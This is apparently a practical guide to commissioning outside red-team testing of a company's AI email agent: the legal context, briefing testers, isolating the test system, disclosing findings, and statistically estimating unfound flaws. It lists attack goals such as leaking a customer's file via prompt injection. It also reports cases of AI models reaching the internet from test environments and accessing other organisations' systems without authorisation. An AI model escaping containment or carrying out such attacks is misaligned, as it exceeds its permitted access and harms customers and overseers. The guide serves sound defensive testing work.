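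From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an ordinary red-team exercise against the email agent would probably not count.

Auditors on the register may not audit their own work. They can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit can't seek a job with the client until it ends. Accountants can follow their own professional rules instead. Registration isn't a recommendation by the state, so a buyer still has to judge the auditor's skill.

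#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check whether each company's controls work. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems found.

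The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't name a common auditor or set a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Signatories could therefore keep their promise with assessments of very different depth.

None of these measures requires the email company to hire anyone. Its duties are more likely to come from a customer contract, an insurer's conditions or industry rules, such as the payment-card standard's requirement for penetration tests. The company should read the exact wording, because an audit and a red-team report can't replace each other, and a customer that demands "an independent audit" may not accept a red-team report.

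### Briefing the testers

The company begins with the harm it wants the testers to try to cause. Ahmad and colleagues advise pairing each area of testing with questions about what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. For example, "Can someone without an account make the agent send one customer's file to another person?" is a better brief than "Test our AI for prompt injection" because it identifies the harm, the victim and the attacker.

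The company's staff usually set the first priorities because they know the system best, but those priorities will have the same gaps as their tests. The brief should therefore reserve some time for the outside specialists to pursue their own goals.

#### Access to the system

Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that a developer can give to testers. Testing a model without safeguards shows the worst it can do, but the results may be of little use once the developer adds safeguards. Testing the released product shows exactly what users encounter, including the monitoring and enforcement, but by then users may already have encountered any flaws. For the email agent, testing a complete copy of the version the company is about to release largely avoids both problems. A second copy with the filter switched off would show how many attacks only the filter stops.

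Testers also need the agent's standing instructions, a list of its tools and permissions, a description of its filters, and logs of its actions. A real attacker may have none of this, but can spend months learning how the agent behaves, while the testers have only four weeks. If the two testers each spend five days working out what they could have read in a two-page document, the company pays $15,000 for those ten days at the illustrative rate. Testing without a description of the defences can also make them look stronger than they are, as happened with MELON.

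If the company wants to know how far a stranger could get, the testers can start without the documents and receive them a few days later. The report should give the results for each stage separately.

#### An example of a brief

| Item | Terms for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Goals | Get another customer's file out, change a customer's address, obtain a false refund |
| System | A frozen copy of the next release, with its model version, instructions and filters on record |
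| Access | Instructions, tools, permissions, filter descriptions and full logs, from the third day |
| Time | 40 working days in total: 4 without documents, 21 on the set goals, 10 on the testers' own ideas, 5 for the retest |
| Automated attacks | 20 scenarios, up to 500 tries each, with an attacking model that both sides agree on |
| Accounts and data | Test accounts, invented customers and fake payment cards |
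| Stopping | A named engineer who can halt the test at any hour |
| Results | Every successful attack in a form the company can rerun |

The contract should state how many attacks the firm will try per scenario. Otherwise, a firm that tries five could report the same clean result as one that tries 500.

The company also needs permission from the model's provider and from any firm that hosts the system. Without it, their automatic checks may suspend the company's account after a few thousand hostile emails, and the testers could attack equipment that the company has no right to test.

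### Isolating the test

A test system that everyone believes is closed can still be connected to the outside world. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environment. These incidents involved advanced models and specialist teams, so a smaller company shouldn't rely on a diagram as proof that its own test environment is closed.

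Before the first attack, the email company can check that the test copy has no connection to outside systems. From inside the copy, an engineer tries to open an outside web page, look up an outside address and send an email to an account the company controls. All of these attempts should fail, and the monitoring should record them. The engineer repeats the check after every change to the environment, because one new tool can open a connection.

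The test copy should contain nothing worth stealing. It needs invented customers, passwords that work nowhere else, and a mail server that keeps every outgoing message in a local folder. If the agent has to browse the web, the company can provide a few imitation sites. Testers can then carry out a full attack without sending a real contract to anyone.

Some flaws appear only in the live system, for example when a real mail server handles a forged sender differently from the test server. A small live test can check for these by sending a few harmless emails between test accounts while someone watches. The testers should stop as soon as they have shown that an attack works, rather than go on to find out how many files they could take.

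### Findings, disclosure and the paid retest

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI asks outside testers to record, for each finding, the prompt and the model's response, the type of problem, its risk level, and the reasons for that rating. For an agent, the report should also include the complete email, how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, and the details the company records for its own tests. An engineer who didn't take part in the test should be able to reproduce the attack from the report alone, because otherwise the company can't add it to its regression suite.

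The contract should settle who may learn about a flaw, and when. If the flaw is in the provider's model, other companies are exposed too, so the testers need permission to tell the provider promptly. The testers may also want to publish their findings. The company could agree to this, with customer details removed, once a repair is in use, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if there is no repair. Outsiders will find the assessment less credible if the contract lets the company suppress any finding forever. The contract should also say when the testers must delete their copies of the company's files.

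The company should pay for the retest in advance, because the budget may be spent by the time the repairs are ready. In the example brief, the testers return for five days after the repairs to try the original attacks again and then look for ways around each repair. The fee should be the same whether the agent passes or fails, because a bonus for a clean result would give the testers a reason to try less hard.

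### Estimating what both teams missed

The simplest measure of what outsiders added is the number of flaws they found that the company didn't know about. Before the assessment begins, the company's staff list every flaw they have found and give the list to someone who won't show it to the testers. Suppose the staff found 20 flaws, the outsiders found 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 5 new flaws, so a $60,000 fee works out to $12,000 for each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how serious the flaws are, since one that lets a thief collect refunds may justify the whole fee, while five that produce odd wording probably don't.

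The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team has found. The outsiders found 10 of the 20 flaws on the staff's list, or half. If they were equally good at finding all the other flaws, their 15 findings are also half of the total, so there are about 30 flaws:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from 25, the number already found, to about 36, which would leave between 0 and 11 flaws unfound.

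#### Why similar methods make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find a flaw the staff found than any other flaw. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find, and two teams that use the same public attacks will find and miss many of the same ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total.

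Suppose the agent really has 60 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard.

| | Easy flaws (20) | Hard flaws (40) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's staff | 80% found: 16 | 10% found: 4 | 20 |
| Outsiders | 60% found: 12 | 7.5% found: 3 | 15 |
| Expected on both lists | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The counts are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives a total of about 30. But 35 flaws remain unfound, not 5, and nearly all are hard to find. In the extreme case, two teams that run the same automated scan produce identical lists, and the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining flaws.

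The estimate can also be too high. If the staff examine only permissions and the outsiders examine only the wording of emails, their lists will hardly overlap, even if there are few flaws. The same happens if the company tells the outsiders to ignore everything on its list. Both teams have to test the same version with the same goals, preferably using different methods.

The outside specialists and the staff also have to count flaws in the same way. Ten emails that all exploit one missing check on recipients reveal one flaw. If the specialists count them as ten and the staff as one, their totals can't be compared.

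If the company keeps the list secret, the outsiders will spend some of their time on flaws it already knows about. The company can limit this by showing them the list halfway through and using only the findings from the first half to estimate how many flaws remain. Because similar methods are so common, the company should treat the estimate as a likely minimum and shouldn't stop looking just because it is zero.

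### Signs of a poor assessment

A weak assessment can produce a long report with a reassuring conclusion. Several signs are visible before anyone checks the technical details:

- The testers used only a fixed list of known attacks, which the filter may already block.
- They tested the model in a chat window and had no access to the system around it.
- The report gives no hours, attempts or attacking model, so a reader can't tell a failed attack from a brief one.
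- The agent "passed", with no version number, date or list of changes that would end the result's validity.
- The findings have no examples that the company can rerun.
- The firm recommends its own product as the repair for most of what it found.

A report can avoid all of these and still leave out the most important part of the system. California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to state which matters within the agreed scope it didn't assess, and to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. Any buyer can copy this requirement into a contract.

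A useful conclusion about the email agent would be more specific than "secure against prompt injection". It might read: "Two testers with full documentation tested version 4.2 in January, using 35 working days and 10,000 automated attempts. They extracted a customer's file in 3 of 20 scenarios before the repairs and in none afterwards. They did not test scanned attachments, because the test copy could not read them. This result no longer applies if the model, tools, permissions or data sources change."
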